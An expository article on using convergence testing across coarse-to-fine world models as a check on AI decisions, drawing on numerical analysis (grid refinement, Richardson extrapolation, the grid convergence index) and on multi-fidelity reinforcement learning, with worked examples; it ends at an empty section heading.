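# Convergence testing across model fidelities as a check on AI decisions

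## The proposal and where it came from

Convergence testing is a routine check in scientific computing. An engineer calculating the stress in a bracket solves the problem on a computer, then solves it again in finer detail. If the answer hardly changes, the engineer has some grounds for relying on it. An AI system could in principle check its decisions in a similar way, by working out what to do under a rough description of the world, then under more detailed ones, and seeing whether the recommended action changes.

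In a small example with invented figures, a delivery firm's route planner has to get a van to a hospital, either over the bridge or by the ring road. The planner can estimate the journey in three ways, each more detailed than the last.

| Level | What the model represents | Bridge | Ring road | Recommended route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distance and average speed | 30 min | 38 min | Bridge |
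| 2 | The same, plus usual traffic at that hour | 44 min | 40 min | Ring road |
| 3 | The same, plus every traffic light | 45 min | 42 min | Ring road |

Each row is a model, meaning a description of the world that predicts what follows from each available action. Fidelity is how much detail a model represents. More detail usually takes more computing time, and it does not necessarily make the model more accurate. If the planner took its traffic-light timings from a ten-year-old survey, level 3 could be worse than level 2 despite being more detailed. A level is one model in a set ordered from coarse to fine. Models at adjacent levels are neighbours, and refinement means moving to the next finer level. A decision gap exists when two neighbours recommend different actions. There is one between levels 1 and 2 but none between levels 2 and 3, which recommend the same action even though both predicted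 journey times are longer at level 3.

Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that the computer solved the model correctly, so that the planner added up its minutes properly and found the fastest route under its own assumptions. Validation means checking that the model describes the real world well enough for its intended use, for instance by comparing the predicted times with the times that vans actually took. A planner can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, if the police closed the ring road this morning and no level represents closures, levels 2 and 3 will agree on a route that the van cannot take.

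### Why an AI would keep several models

The suggestion that an AI might test its decisions for convergence came from a reader's comment on an essay about AI safety. Kaj Sotala's four-essay series *Concept Safety* (2019) treats concepts and ontologies (an ontology is the set of things a mind takes the world to contain) as tools for achieving one's values. The last essay, first published in May 2015, extends this idea from single concepts to whole models of the world.

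The term "world model" has since become common in AI research. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes it as a re-emerging central theme. The paper uses the term for an AI system's internal representation of the world, which matters most when the system must anticipate change and decide under uncertainty. Sotala used the term broadly, to include both a theory of particle physics and a working knowledge of how people behave around others.

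The essay disputed an assumption in earlier discussions of AI safety, that an AI which thinks in terms of classical physics would, on learning quantum mechanics, rebuild its whole picture of the world on the new theory because the new theory is the true one. Sotala thought this assumption natural for anyone who had AIXI in mind. AIXI is a mathematical idealisation of a rational agent that always looks for the simplest program that would reproduce everything it has observed, however long that program takes to run. On learning quantum mechanics, such an agent would try to derive every large-scale event from first principles. A real machine would not have the computing power to do this. It would rely instead on scale separation, the fact that concepts from a system's own scale often describe it well enough, so that it could, for example, plan a delivery round without modelling electrons.

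One reader objected that the argument depends entirely on the quantum model needing more computation than the classical one. If both needed the same amount, the AI would always prefer the more general quantum model, even for goals that only the classical model can express. The objection may be right for a single small system, but it does not extend to the world as a whole. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that an agent that is part of the environment it reasons about is smaller than that environment, so it cannot store an accurate and detailed model of all of it. Faster hardware would let the agent refine some parts of its model, but it would still have to model most of the world coarsely.

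Sotala gives the example of an AI trying to please the person it is talking with. It can predict the person's response with a low-resolution psychological model, which takes one second and is right 80% of the time, or with a high-resolution one, which takes five seconds and is right 95% of the time. The better choice depends on how much good a correct prediction does, how much harm a wrong one does, and how much the person minds waiting four more seconds for each reply.

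If every second of waiting is equally bad, the trade-off is easy to calculate. The detailed model raises the chance of a correct prediction by 15 percentage points but takes four seconds longer, so it is worth running when a mistake is worse than about 27 seconds of waiting (4 / 0.15). In small talk, where a misjudged reply might be as annoying as a ten-second pause, the AI should use the cruder model. If a misjudged reply does as much harm as a minute's delay, it should use the detailed one.

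The essay puts this in the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. The usual definition takes the value of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to be the reward one expects from following it, given the state one is in. The essay adds the world-model as a further condition:

value = expected reward, given the state *s*, the policy *π* and the world-model *m*

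The model *m* affects this value because different models predict different consequences. Running the model also takes time. If an AI chooses the slower psychological model, four seconds will pass and its conversation partner will be slightly more impatient, so choosing a model is itself a kind of action. The model also affects the agent's future policy, because an agent's beliefs shape what it will do later.

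This leads to circularity, because the AI uses its current model to judge whether another model would serve it better. The current model might always seem best by its own assessment, and the AI would then never switch. To avoid this, Sotala suggested a simple learning mechanism that records how much reward the AI has earned with each model in each kind of situation and favours the models with the best record. Sotala also speculated that the basal ganglia, brain structures that help to select actions, do something similar in people.

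A record of past rewards is useful for repeated choices. The delivery firm, for example, will find out within weeks which of its three models gets vans to hospitals on time. But the AI has little or no such record for a situation it has never faced or a decision it can make only once. A convergence test looks attractive in these cases because the AI can run it before acting, without any history of outcomes.

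### The procedure in the comment

The commenter set out the proposal in four sentences. As a procedure it runs like this:

1. The AI keeps a large number of models, ranging from high-energy physics to the social sciences, and finds the one that looks most suitable for the problem.
2. It runs several models in the neighbourhood of that one.
3. It checks that the solution is not very sensitive to an increase in resolution, meaning the use of progressively more detailed models.
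4. If two neighbouring models show a decision gap, it puts the problem aside and tries to fill the gaps in its understanding of the world.
5. It returns to the problem and tests for convergence again in the light of what it has learned.

Steps 2 and 3 apply ordinary engineering practice to decisions, but step 4 departs from it. An engineer whose answer still changes under refinement will normally refine again, because the equations stay the same and only the computer's approximation to them is in doubt. The commenter's AI instead learns more about the world, because the proposal treats a decision gap as a sign of ignorance.

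Different answers from two models are sometimes a reason to gather more information. When the planner's first two models give different answers about the bridge because of traffic, the planner might do well to check a live camera before sending the van. But level 1 may be too crude for the job, and level 2 may already contain the fact that level 1 lacks. In that case the planner has nothing to find out and should go with level 2. The commenter did not distinguish the two cases, and an AI that could not tell them apart would spend a lot of effort investigating things it already knew.

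The two psychological models allow a rough estimate of the effort involved. Suppose each makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether someone will like a joke. If one model is right 80% of the time and the other 95%, they must disagree in between 15% and 25% of cases, and in 23% if their errors are independent. An AI that ran both before each reply would spend six seconds instead of five, and in roughly one reply out of five it would also stop to improve its understanding of the person it was talking to. That would be absurd in conversation, but it might be reasonable for a choice that someone makes once and cannot reverse.

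The commenter wrote of "validating convergence", but in engineering terms a convergence test is mainly verification, because it compares computed results with each other rather than with observations of the world. Validation happens at step 4, if at all, when the AI gathers new facts and checks which of its models were right about them.

When someone in the discussion asked for references, the commenter pointed to three encyclopedia topics: the rate of convergence, the convergence of numerical methods for ordinary differential equations (equations for how a quantity changes, typically over time), and numerical stability, which concerns whether small errors shrink or grow as a calculation proceeds. The commenter added that researchers elsewhere have already solved most of the sub-problems in any new line of work, and that the hard part is stating them abstractly enough to search for them.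 This roughly fits the proposal, which refers to a body of theory but includes no algorithm, threshold or experiment.

### What the comment leaves open

Convergence testing first needs a way to order the models. Computational grids are ordered by the spacing between points, and halving the spacing gives the next level. No such number orders theories from the social sciences down to high-energy physics. A theory of voting describes different things from a theory of quarks, rather than the same things at lower resolution, and a goal that makes sense in one may have no clear counterpart in the other. The planner's three models are easy to rank only because each keeps everything in the previous one and adds something.

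It is also unclear what the AI should compare. The comment treats the sensitivity of "the solution" and a "decision gap" as the same thing, but they can differ. If heavy rain added fifteen minutes to both routes, a model that included rain would change every estimate but not the choice. If a refinement took the bridge from 44 minutes to 41 and the ring road from 40 to 42, it would hardly change the estimates but would reverse the choice. Another reader of the essay gave a reason to compare actions. That reader argued that a method of choosing is good if it picks good options, but that this gives it no advantage over another method that picks the same ones. If quantum physics recommends the same actions as classical physics, there is therefore little incentive to stick with the classical model. Nor does a flaw in the reasoning show that the choice was bad, just as a faulty trial does not show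 that the convicted person is innocent. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but an AI that compares only actions loses information about how close the choice was. If the ring road is faster by twenty minutes in one model and by thirty seconds in another, both models recommend it, but a small change to the second could reverse its recommendation.

"Not very sensitive" doesn't specify how much change to tolerate, and no single threshold would work, because a shift of two minutes matters little when the routes differ by twenty but decides the choice when they differ by one. A third reader asked whether one could calculate error bounds on a world-model's outputs from its predictive accuracy or its complexity. The AI could then compare those bounds with the difference between its options. The commenter's procedure also has no rule for how many neighbours to run, or for when to stop if the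 recommendation keeps changing from one level to the next.

If the AI finds a gap and needs to learn more, it knows that the two models disagree, but not which fact would settle the disagreement or whether that fact is worth the time or money needed to get it. The planner could phone a driver who is on the bridge now, buy a month of traffic data, or send someone out to time the lights. The call takes a minute. Timing the lights would take far longer than the journey, and the lights do not affect the choice according to level 3's figures.

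The last difficulty is how much agreement between the two psychological models proves. The detailed model is wrong in 5% of cases when the AI uses it alone. If the two models' errors are independent, their shared predictions are wrong in only about 1.3% of the cases where they agree, so agreement is useful evidence. But if the crude model also fails wherever the detailed one does, as it might when both leave out the same fact about the person, that figure rises to about 5.9%. The check then takes an extra second and makes the AI slightly too confident.

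## How a grid refinement study estimates error

The three encyclopedia topics that the commenter recommended belong to numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with approximate computation. By running a simulation at three levels of grid refinement, engineers can calculate how fast the answer is converging, what value it is approaching and roughly how much error remains. The calculation assumes that error shrinks according to a simple rule as the grid gets finer, and it can be badly wrong when that rule does not hold.

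### Solving a continuous problem in finite steps

The temperature along a metal bar varies continuously, but a computer can store it at only finitely many points. Engineers therefore discretize the problem, which means they replace it with one that has finitely many points or steps. The discretization error is the difference between the exact solutions of the discretized and original problems.

The equation y' = −10y shows what can go wrong. It describes a quantity that shrinks at ten times its current size per unit of time, so from a starting value of 1 it falls to about 0.00005 after one unit. The simplest way to solve it by computer, the explicit Euler method, moves forward in steps of length h and treats the rate of change as constant during each step:

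new y = y + h × (−10y) = (1 − 10h) × y

Each step multiplies y by 1 − 10h. With h = 0.05 the factor is 0.5, and the computed values are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, shrinking toward zero as they should. With h = 0.25 the factor is −1.5, and the values are 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375, 5.06. They alternate in sign and get further from zero at each step, even though every multiplication is correct. This is called numerical instability, and for this equation it occurs when h exceeds 0.2.

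Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, distinguishes three properties of a numerical method. A method is consistent if its discrete equations approach the original equations as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. It is stable if errors do not grow as the computation moves forward. It converges if its solution approaches the solution of the original problem as the spacing shrinks. A method's equations can be consistent without its solution converging.

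Under the Lax equivalence theorem, a consistent method for a linear, well-posed initial value problem converges if and only if it is stable. An initial value problem starts from a known state and works forward in time. It is well posed if it has exactly one solution and a small change in the starting state causes only a small change in that solution. It is linear if the unknown quantity and its rates of change appear in the equation only in simple proportion, never squared or multiplied together. The theorem is useful because engineers can check consistency and stability without knowing the exact solution.

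Explicit Euler converges on y' = −10y because the growth disappears once the steps are short enough. Refinement needs more care when a problem is divided into steps in both space and time. In the simplest explicit method for heat flow along a bar, the longest stable time step is proportional to the square of the distance between points, so halving the distance cuts this limit to a quarter. Halving the distance without shortening the time step can make a stable computation unstable, and the finer grid then gives a worse answer.

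The theorem does not cover nonlinear equations, such as those for most fluid flows. It also does not give the size of the error on any particular grid, so engineers have to estimate it by comparing results from several grids.

### The observed order and the extrapolated answer

Suppose an engineer computes one number, such as the drag on a wing, using three grids. Let f1 be the result on the finest grid, f2 on the medium grid and f3 on the coarsest. The refinement ratio r is the spacing of one grid divided by that of the next finer one. If the finest spacing is h, the other two are rh and r²h.

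For a smooth solution the discretization error is a sum of terms in h, h², h³ and so on. When h is small enough, the lowest power present outweighs the rest, and the error is close to

E = C h^p

where C is a constant and p is the order of convergence. With p = 1, halving the spacing halves the error, and with p = 2 it cuts the error to a quarter. The grids fine enough for this single term to dominate make up the asymptotic range.

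The engineer does not know C, p or the exact answer, but three results are enough to find all three. Each result equals the exact answer plus its error, so subtracting one result from another removes the exact answer:

f2 − f1 = C h^p (r^p − 1)

f3 − f2 = r^p × C h^p (r^p − 1)

Dividing the second line by the first leaves r^p, and taking logarithms gives the observed order:

p = ln[(f3 − f2) / (f2 − f1)] / ln r

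The first line also gives the error on the finest grid, C h^p, as (f2 − f1) / (r^p − 1). Subtracting this error from f1 gives an estimate of the answer at zero spacing:

extrapolated value = f1 + (f1 − f2) / (r^p − 1)

This is Richardson extrapolation. Lewis Fry Richardson used an early version of it in 1910 to improve two solutions for the stresses in a masonry dam. Roy notes that Richardson had worked out both solutions by hand.

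The difference between the two finest results can be much larger or smaller than the estimated error, which also depends on r and the order of the method. Roy shows that if two results differ by 5%, the estimated error is 0.71% for a third-order method with r = 2, but 9.1% for a first-order method with r = 1.5. The difference is most misleading when r is close to 1, because two nearly identical grids will give nearly identical answers however wrong both are. For a second-order method with r = 1.1, r^p − 1 is only 0.21, so a difference of 1% implies an error of nearly 5%. Similarly, if an AI compared two almost identical models, they would be expected to agree, so their agreement would reveal little about the error they share.

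To make refinement studies comparable, Patrick Roache proposed the grid convergence index in *Perspective* (1994):

GCI = Fs × |(f2 − f1) / f1| / (r^p − 1)

Fs is a safety factor. Without it, the true error would be about as likely to exceed the estimate as to fall below it. Roache recommended 3 when the engineer has only two grids and must assume the order, and 1.25 when there are three or more and the observed order is close to the theoretical one. When Fs is 3 and a second-order method is used with the spacing halved, r^p − 1 is also 3, so the two cancel and the index equals the difference between the grids. For any other method or ratio, the same factor makes the index roughly the difference that a second-order method would have given with the spacing halved.

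### NASA's inlet example

The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, applies these formulas to the air inlet of a supersonic aircraft. The quantity of interest is pressure recovery, the fraction of the incoming air's total pressure that the inlet preserves. Each grid has twice as many points in each of two directions as the next coarser grid, so r = 2.

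| Grid | Relative spacing | Pressure recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 1 | 0.97050 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.96854 |
| Coarse | 4 | 0.96178 |

The calculation takes four steps:

1. The result rises by 0.00676 from the coarse grid to the medium one and by 0.00196 from the medium grid to the fine one. The first change is 3.449 times the second, so the observed order is ln 3.449 / ln 2 = 1.786.
2. Since r^p is 3.449, r^p − 1 is 2.449. The extrapolated value is 0.97050 + 0.00196 / 2.449 = 0.97130.
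3. With a safety factor of 1.25, the index for the two finer grids is 1.25 × (0.00196 / 0.97050) / 2.449, or 0.103%.
4. The same formula gives 0.356% for the two coarser grids. In the asymptotic range this should be r^p times the finer index, and 0.356 / (3.449 × 0.103) comes to 1.002.

The observed order is lower than the method's theoretical order of 2. The tutorial attributes this mostly to uneven grid spacing, shock waves, turbulence modelling and similar complications. It reports the answer as 0.97130 with an error band of 0.103%, or 0.001. Engineers more often centre the band on the result from the finest grid, which here gives a range from 0.9695 to 0.9715.

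Step 4 is weaker evidence than it looks. The tutorial says the value of 1.002 means that the solutions are well within the asymptotic range. But r^p comes from the same three results, so substituting it into the formula cancels everything except f1 / f2, which is 0.97050 / 0.96854, or 1.002. The value is therefore near 1 whenever the two finest results are close together, whatever the order of convergence. The observed order is better evidence, since at 1.786 it is fairly near the theoretical 2. A similar order from a fourth grid would be stronger evidence still.

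### A test against a known answer

Checking whether the band is right requires a problem with a known exact answer. The inlet's exact pressure recovery is unknown, so this check uses the equation y' = −10y instead. If y starts at 1, its exact value at time 0.1 is 0.3679. Explicit Euler gives 0.2500 with steps of 0.05, 0.3164 with steps of 0.025 and 0.3436 with steps of 0.0125.

The observed order from these three results is 1.29, although the theoretical order of the method is 1. The extrapolated value is 0.3625, closer to the true value than any of the three results. With a safety factor of 1.25, the band around the finest result runs from 0.3200 to 0.3672, and the true value lies just outside it.

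The band is too narrow because the observed order, p, is too high. A higher p makes r^p − 1 larger and the estimated error smaller, so results that seem to converge faster than the method allows produce bands that understate the error. Capping p at its theoretical value, as Roache advised, would have widened the band enough to include the true value. Halving the step once more also gives a band that includes it. The new result is 0.3561, the observed order from the three finest results falls to 1.13, and the band runs from 0.3429 to 0.3693.

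### Results that swing or diverge

The formula for p works only if successive results move in the same direction. Xing and Stern, in *Factors of Safety for Richardson Extrapolation*, check this with the convergence ratio R, the change between the two finer grids divided by the change between the two coarser ones:

R = (f2 − f1) / (f3 − f2)

The possible values of R define four types of behaviour, shown here with invented results.

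| R | Type | Example, coarse to fine |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Monotonic convergence | 10, 12, 13 |
| Above 1 | Monotonic divergence | 10, 11, 13 |
| Between −1 and 0 | Oscillatory convergence | 10, 12, 11 |
| Below −1 | Oscillatory divergence | 10, 11, 9 |

For the inlet, R is 0.00196 / 0.00676, or 0.29, so its results converge monotonically. The manuscript of *Richardson Extrapolation-based Discretization Uncertainty Estimation for Computational Fluid Dynamics*, by Phillips and Roy, describes the four types correctly but inverts the ratio. Anyone who used the printed formula would get 3.45 for the inlet and conclude that its results diverge.

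Unlike p, R does not depend on the spacing, so one can calculate it for any three results in order. The route planner's estimates for the bridge were 30, 44 and 45 minutes, which gives an R of 0.07. Its estimates for the ring road were 38, 40 and 42 minutes, which gives an R of 1. Only the bridge estimate looks nearly settled. But the planner's levels have no numerical spacing, so it cannot calculate an order, an extrapolated value or an error band.

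Three results are also too few to show whether a change of direction is a real oscillation or a single turning point between two trends. In an invented example, the exact answer is 100 and a method returns 100 − 3h + h², where h is the grid spacing. It gives 104 at a spacing of 4, and 98 at spacings of both 2 and 1. The two error terms have opposite signs and their changes cancel between the two finer grids, so those results agree exactly even though both are wrong by 2%. At a spacing of 0.5, the result changes again, to 98.75.

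Roy (2003), in *Grid Convergence Error Analysis for Mixed-Order Numerical Schemes*, found this kind of cancellation in a simulation of nitrogen flowing at eight times the speed of sound over a blunt cone. The method was second order in smooth flow but dropped to first order at the shock wave, where pressure jumps abruptly, and the resulting error spread downstream. Roy used eight grids, from 8 × 6 cells up to 1,024 × 512. At one point near the nose, the computed pressure fell as the grid got finer and then rose again. Even on the three finest grids, the observed order at points along the surface ranged from large negative numbers to eight. An error estimate that included both first- and second-order terms handled the turning points well, but the simpler first-order estimate did better where the pressure converged steadily. An engineer would therefore need to know whether the pressure was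 converging steadily before choosing an estimate.

### How often the bands contain the true error

The usual target is for 95% of error bands to contain the true error. Phillips and Roy tested several versions on problems whose errors they could calculate. For many of these problems, they chose a solution first and then added terms to the equations to make it exact, a technique called the method of manufactured solutions. They estimated the error in quantities such as pressure and velocity at every shared grid point in 777 sets of grids, about 1.6 million estimates in all.

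| Method | Bands containing the true error |
|---|---|
| Least-squares fit to four or more grids, 2009 version | 97.7% |
| Xing and Stern's variable safety factor | 97.5% |
| Least-squares fit to four or more grids, 2010 version | 97.0% |
| GCI, factor 1.25 or 3 depending on observed order | 95.8% |
| GCI, two grids, factor 3 | 95.2% |
| GCI, order averaged over the whole grid, factor 1.25 | 92.6% |
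| Correction-factor method | 89.7% |
| Richardson estimate with no safety factor | 49.8% |

The last row confirms that the unadjusted estimate is too small about half the time. High coverage isn't enough to make a method good, since a safety factor of 1,000 would almost always cover the true error but give a uselessly wide band. The least-squares methods achieved their high coverage partly by greatly overestimating the error. Phillips and Roy preferred Xing and Stern's method, which had similar coverage with narrower bands and needed only three grids.

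These percentages probably overstate how well the methods work. Phillips and Roy acknowledge that the asymptotic range was relatively easy to reach in their test problems. The 1.6 million estimates are also far from independent, because errors travel from one part of a grid to another, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent estimates would.

Xing and Stern had earlier found lower coverage for the ordinary index with a factor of 1.25. They collected 329 sets of three grids, all converging monotonically, from 17 studies of fluids, heat and structures. The band contained the true error in 83.9% of all the sets, but in only 45% of the 60 sets where the observed order was more than 1.1 times the theoretical one, as in the Euler example. Their own method widens the band sharply in these cases and reached 97% coverage overall. However, they had tuned its constants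 on the same data until it passed, so the 97.5% that Phillips and Roy later found on other problems is better evidence for the method.

### Why real problems often miss the asymptotic range

All these methods work best when the grids are fine enough for one error term to dominate, which can take a great deal of computation. Halving the spacing in three dimensions and in time multiplies the work by 16, so with three such levels, the finest simulation takes 256 times as much work as the coarsest. Lockard (2010) points out in *In search of grid converged solutions* that when the finest grid is small enough to run, the coarsest is usually too crude to be useful. Refining the spacing by a factor of √2 at each level, instead of 2, reduces the factor of 256 to 16, but then the engineer can no longer make the coarser grids by deleting every other point of the finest.

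Lockard, a NASA researcher, simulated air flowing past two cylinders, one behind the other, on grids of 1.35, 10.1 and 78.3 million points. The method was second order, but the observed order for drag on the upstream cylinder was 0.175, with an error band of 22%. The error band for fluctuations in its lift was 1,070%. The downstream cylinder's better figures for drag, an observed order of 1.85 and a band of 2.7%, were a coincidence, because that cylinder sits in the wake of the upstream one and its forces cannot be well resolved if the flow reaching it is not.

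A simulation of an aircraft's nose landing gear gave observed orders of convergence of 2.42 and 2.19 for two of the average forces, close to the theoretical 2. Lockard judged this "almost undoubtedly fortuitous", because even the finest grid, with 71 million points, did not resolve some thin layers in the flow. An observed order near the theoretical one is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, to show that the grids are in the asymptotic range.

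A simulation outside the asymptotic range may still be accurate, but a refinement study can't demonstrate it. When Lockard used several methods to approximate the slope of a smooth bell-shaped curve, the higher-order ones reached an acceptable error well before their observed order stabilized. Lockard cites a Lisbon workshop on verification, which concluded that it is safest to assume that results are not in the asymptotic range.

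### Current practice

The main standard for fluid flow and heat transfer is V&V 20, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2021. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) divides verification into two tasks. Code verification tests the software on problems with known solutions, and solution verification estimates the numerical error in the result the engineer wants. Code verification has to come first, because a refinement study of faulty software may converge to the wrong number.

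For solution verification, the standard calls for at least three grids, preferably with a refinement ratio above 1.3 and the same refinement in every direction. The engineer then calculates the observed order, the extrapolated value and the index. Other numerical errors must be small enough not to distort the comparison. Roy recommends keeping rounding error, and the error from stopping an iterative solver early, at least 100 times smaller than the discretization error.

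Weinmeister and Sanjaya (2024), in *Successive Procedure for Solution Verification Based on User Needs*, argue that engineers tend to stop at three grids whether or not three are enough. They propose adding one grid at a time until the observed order is at least 0.5 and no more than 5% above the theoretical order. In their invented example, an engineer uses a second-order method to find the pressure drop across a valve and gets 10, 12 and 13.2 kilopascals on successively finer grids, with a refinement ratio of r = 1.3. The observed order is 1.95, the extrapolated value is 15 kilopascals, and the band around the finest result is ±2.25 kilopascals.

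If the middle result had been 12.2 instead of 12, the observed order would have been 3, which is impossibly fast for a second-order method in its asymptotic range. This small change would also have narrowed the error band by more than half, to about ±1.04, and made the engineer more confident. Under the proposed rule, the engineer keeps adding grids, first a finer one and then a coarser one. A curve fitted to all five results has an order of 1.82 and an extrapolated value of 15.22, well outside the narrow band. An engineer who had trusted that band might also have chosen the wrong valve.

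Extra grids help only if the results belong to the same sequence. Weinmeister and Sanjaya (2025), in *Robust Solution Verification Experiments on Nonuniform Meshes*, list five common sources of trouble:

- jumps in the solution, or first-order errors that the method cannot remove
- grids too coarse for the asymptotic range
- iterative solvers that stop too early
- refinement that is uneven across the grid
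- software that switches to different equations as the grid gets finer

The last of these occurs in some turbulence simulations, which use one approximation near a wall and another further away. The boundary between them depends on the grid spacing, so refining the grid changes the problem as well as the accuracy of its solution, and the results may no longer converge on a single answer. An AI that moved from a psychological model to a biological one would similarly change the problem at every step.

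Researchers still publish results from sequences that fail the tests, and the better papers say so. *SIREN* (2026), which presents software that calculates the waves and drag of a moving vessel, marks every set of results that is not monotonic. Where the observed order is below 0.5, it reports only the result from the finest grid. *Surface-access limitation in catalytic porous monoliths* (2026) describes a chemical reactor simulation in which the last refinement changed the answer more than the previous one did. The paper therefore treats its extrapolated value only as a qualitative guide, and its index as a practical measure of sensitivity to the grid.

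For some equations, engineers can calculate an interval that provably contains the exact solution instead of estimating the error. *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (2026) compares such intervals with the grid convergence index for a medical treatment that applies electric pulses to tissue. In one case, the observed order for the electrical impedance was 0.19, far outside the asymptotic range, and the index gave a band of ±1.3%. The proven interval was about nine times narrower and needed only the finest grid. The proof applies only to the equations as the engineer set them up, and in the same paper two models that were set up wrongly passed a refinement study.

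## Arranging models from coarse to fine

The models an AI uses for decisions may have no equivalent of grid spacing. How much of a refinement study applies to them depends on what the levels are.

| Levels | What orders them | Is there a limit? | Does an observed order mean anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One equation on finer grids | Grid spacing | Yes, the exact solution | Yes, if the grids are fine enough |
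| Simulators of rising cost | Cost, or the designer's judgement | Usually not; the chain stops at the best simulator or the real world | Only if the simulators differ in one adjustable number |
| Theories from different sciences | No single number | None that a machine could compute | No |

### Putting a decision on a grid

Suppose the delivery firm wants to sell an old van. It receives one offer a month, equally likely to be any amount up to 10,000 dollars, and it values money received next month at 80% of money received now. The firm should accept any offer that exceeds the value of waiting. If it waits, it will face the same choice next month, so

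value of waiting = 0.8 × average of max(next offer, value of waiting)

The unknown value appears on both sides of the equation, so dynamic programming starts with a guess, works out the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. On a very coarse grid, the only possible offers are 5,000 and 10,000 dollars. A first guess of zero gives an average of 7,500, and 80% of that is 6,000. With 6,000 as the new guess, the firm would turn down an offer of 5,000, so the average rises to 8,000 and the value of waiting rises to 6,400. The next result is 6,560, and the sequence converges to 6,667.

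The same calculation on finer grids, each with twice as many equally spaced prices, gives these results:

| Prices on the grid | Value of waiting (dollars) | Response to an offer of 5,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,667 | Wait |
| 4 | 5,833 | Wait |
| 8 | 5,417 | Sell |
| 16 | 5,208 | Sell |

The exact value is 5,000, and the error halves at each refinement, so the observed order is 1. Richardson extrapolation from the last two rows gives 5,000. An offer of 5,500 produces a decision gap between the grids with four and eight prices, but the firm needs only a finer grid to resolve it, not more information about the market.

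Chow and Tsitsiklis (1988), in *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control*, give a convergence rate for a large class of such problems. In the simplest case, the state of a system is a number between 0 and 1. At each step a decision-maker observes the state, chooses from a finite list of actions and pays a cost, and the system then moves at random to a new state. The lowest achievable long-run cost from state x, written J(x), satisfies

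J(x) = minimum over actions u of [g(x, u) + α × average of J(next state)]

where g is the immediate cost and α, the discount factor, is the weight on costs one step later. If δ is the grid spacing, the error in J is at most

K × δ / (1 − α)

for some constant K. Halving the spacing therefore halves the bound. The result assumes that costs and transition probabilities are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in state. It also assumes a mixing condition: there are some states that the system has at least a minimum chance of reaching in one step, whatever its current state and whatever the action.

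The bound grows as the decision-maker gives more weight to the future. Raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound ten times larger, so keeping the same guarantee requires a grid ten times finer. Each pass of the calculation considers every pair of grid points, so the finer grid takes about 100 times as much work per pass.

Chow and Tsitsiklis reduce the work by solving the problem roughly on a coarse grid and using the answer as the first guess on the next finer one. Each grid takes about four times as much work as the one before, so all the coarser grids together add only about a third to the work on the finest. An AI that planned this way would get results from neighbouring levels with little extra work. But it would have to run more passes on each grid before comparing the results, because the method moves to the next grid once the error from stopping early is about as small as the discretization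 error.

Convergence can be proved even when its rate is unknown. Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2015), in *On the Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes*, consider problems whose costs and transition probabilities are continuous but not necessarily Lipschitz, with states and actions in a bounded range. They find the best policy for a grid approximation and apply it to the original problem. With discounted costs, the policy's cost approaches the lowest possible as the grid gets finer, but they can determine how fast only under stronger assumptions.

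Grids also become impractical when a state consists of many numbers. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses the fact that n well-placed points can cover a d-dimensional space to within a distance proportional to (1/n)^(1/d). Halving that distance therefore takes 2^d times as many points, which is twice as many when the state is a single number, such as the price of a van, and 128 times as many when it is a robot's seven distance readings.

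### A chain of simulators

Roboticists often work with several simulators that need different amounts of computation, instead of several grids. They usually treat each simulator as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the van sale, for example, the state is the current offer and the actions are to sell or wait.

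The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward one expects from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards:

Q(s, a) = immediate reward + γ × average over next states of the highest Q available there

Here γ is the discount factor. With an offer of 5,500 dollars, the action value is 5,500 for selling and 5,000 for waiting.

*Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators* (Cutler, Walsh and How, 2014) uses action values to link two simulators of a remote-controlled car to the car itself. The simpler simulator assumes that the car follows its instructions perfectly. The second includes wheel slip, and the real car is the top level.

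The levels did not all use the same variables to describe the car, so the algorithm needed a state mapping, a rule for matching states in one model with states in another. The simplest simulator left out the car's rotation rate, so each of its states corresponded to every state in the next simulator with the same position and speed. In the mapping back to the simplest simulator, only states with a rotation rate of zero had a counterpart.

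Once the states match, one can compare the action values. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, count two simulators as close enough if, for every state and action,

|Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(matching state, a)| ≤ β

where β is a bound that the user chooses. (Their printed formula puts a minus sign before the difference, which would let any two simulators pass, but the text makes the intention clear.) Cutler and colleagues use a one-sided version. Their cheap simulator may overvalue an action by any amount but must not undervalue it by more than β. The asymmetry makes sense for an algorithm that tries the most promising actions first. It will try an overvalued action and find out that it is worse than expected, but it might never try an undervalued one.

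The bound β is not a substitute for grid spacing. It limits how far two neighbours may differ, but it does not say that the next pair will differ by less. An example from Cutler and colleagues shows the danger. It has five actions and three levels, with these average rewards:

| Actions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

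The rewards for actions 1 and 2 do not change between levels 1 and 2, and no other action beats them at either level. They would therefore pass a convergence test on those two levels, but at level 3 their rewards are half as large and actions 3 and 4 are better.

Designers can build a chain of models with something like a grid spacing. Sifaou and Simeone (2025), in *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization*, made three simulators of a running robot by multiplying gravity by 2.75, 2 and 1.25. The closer the multiplier is to 1, the finer the model, and one could keep moving it toward 1 to see how the results change. No comparable parameter connects a simulator without wheel slip to one with it.

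### When the algorithms change level

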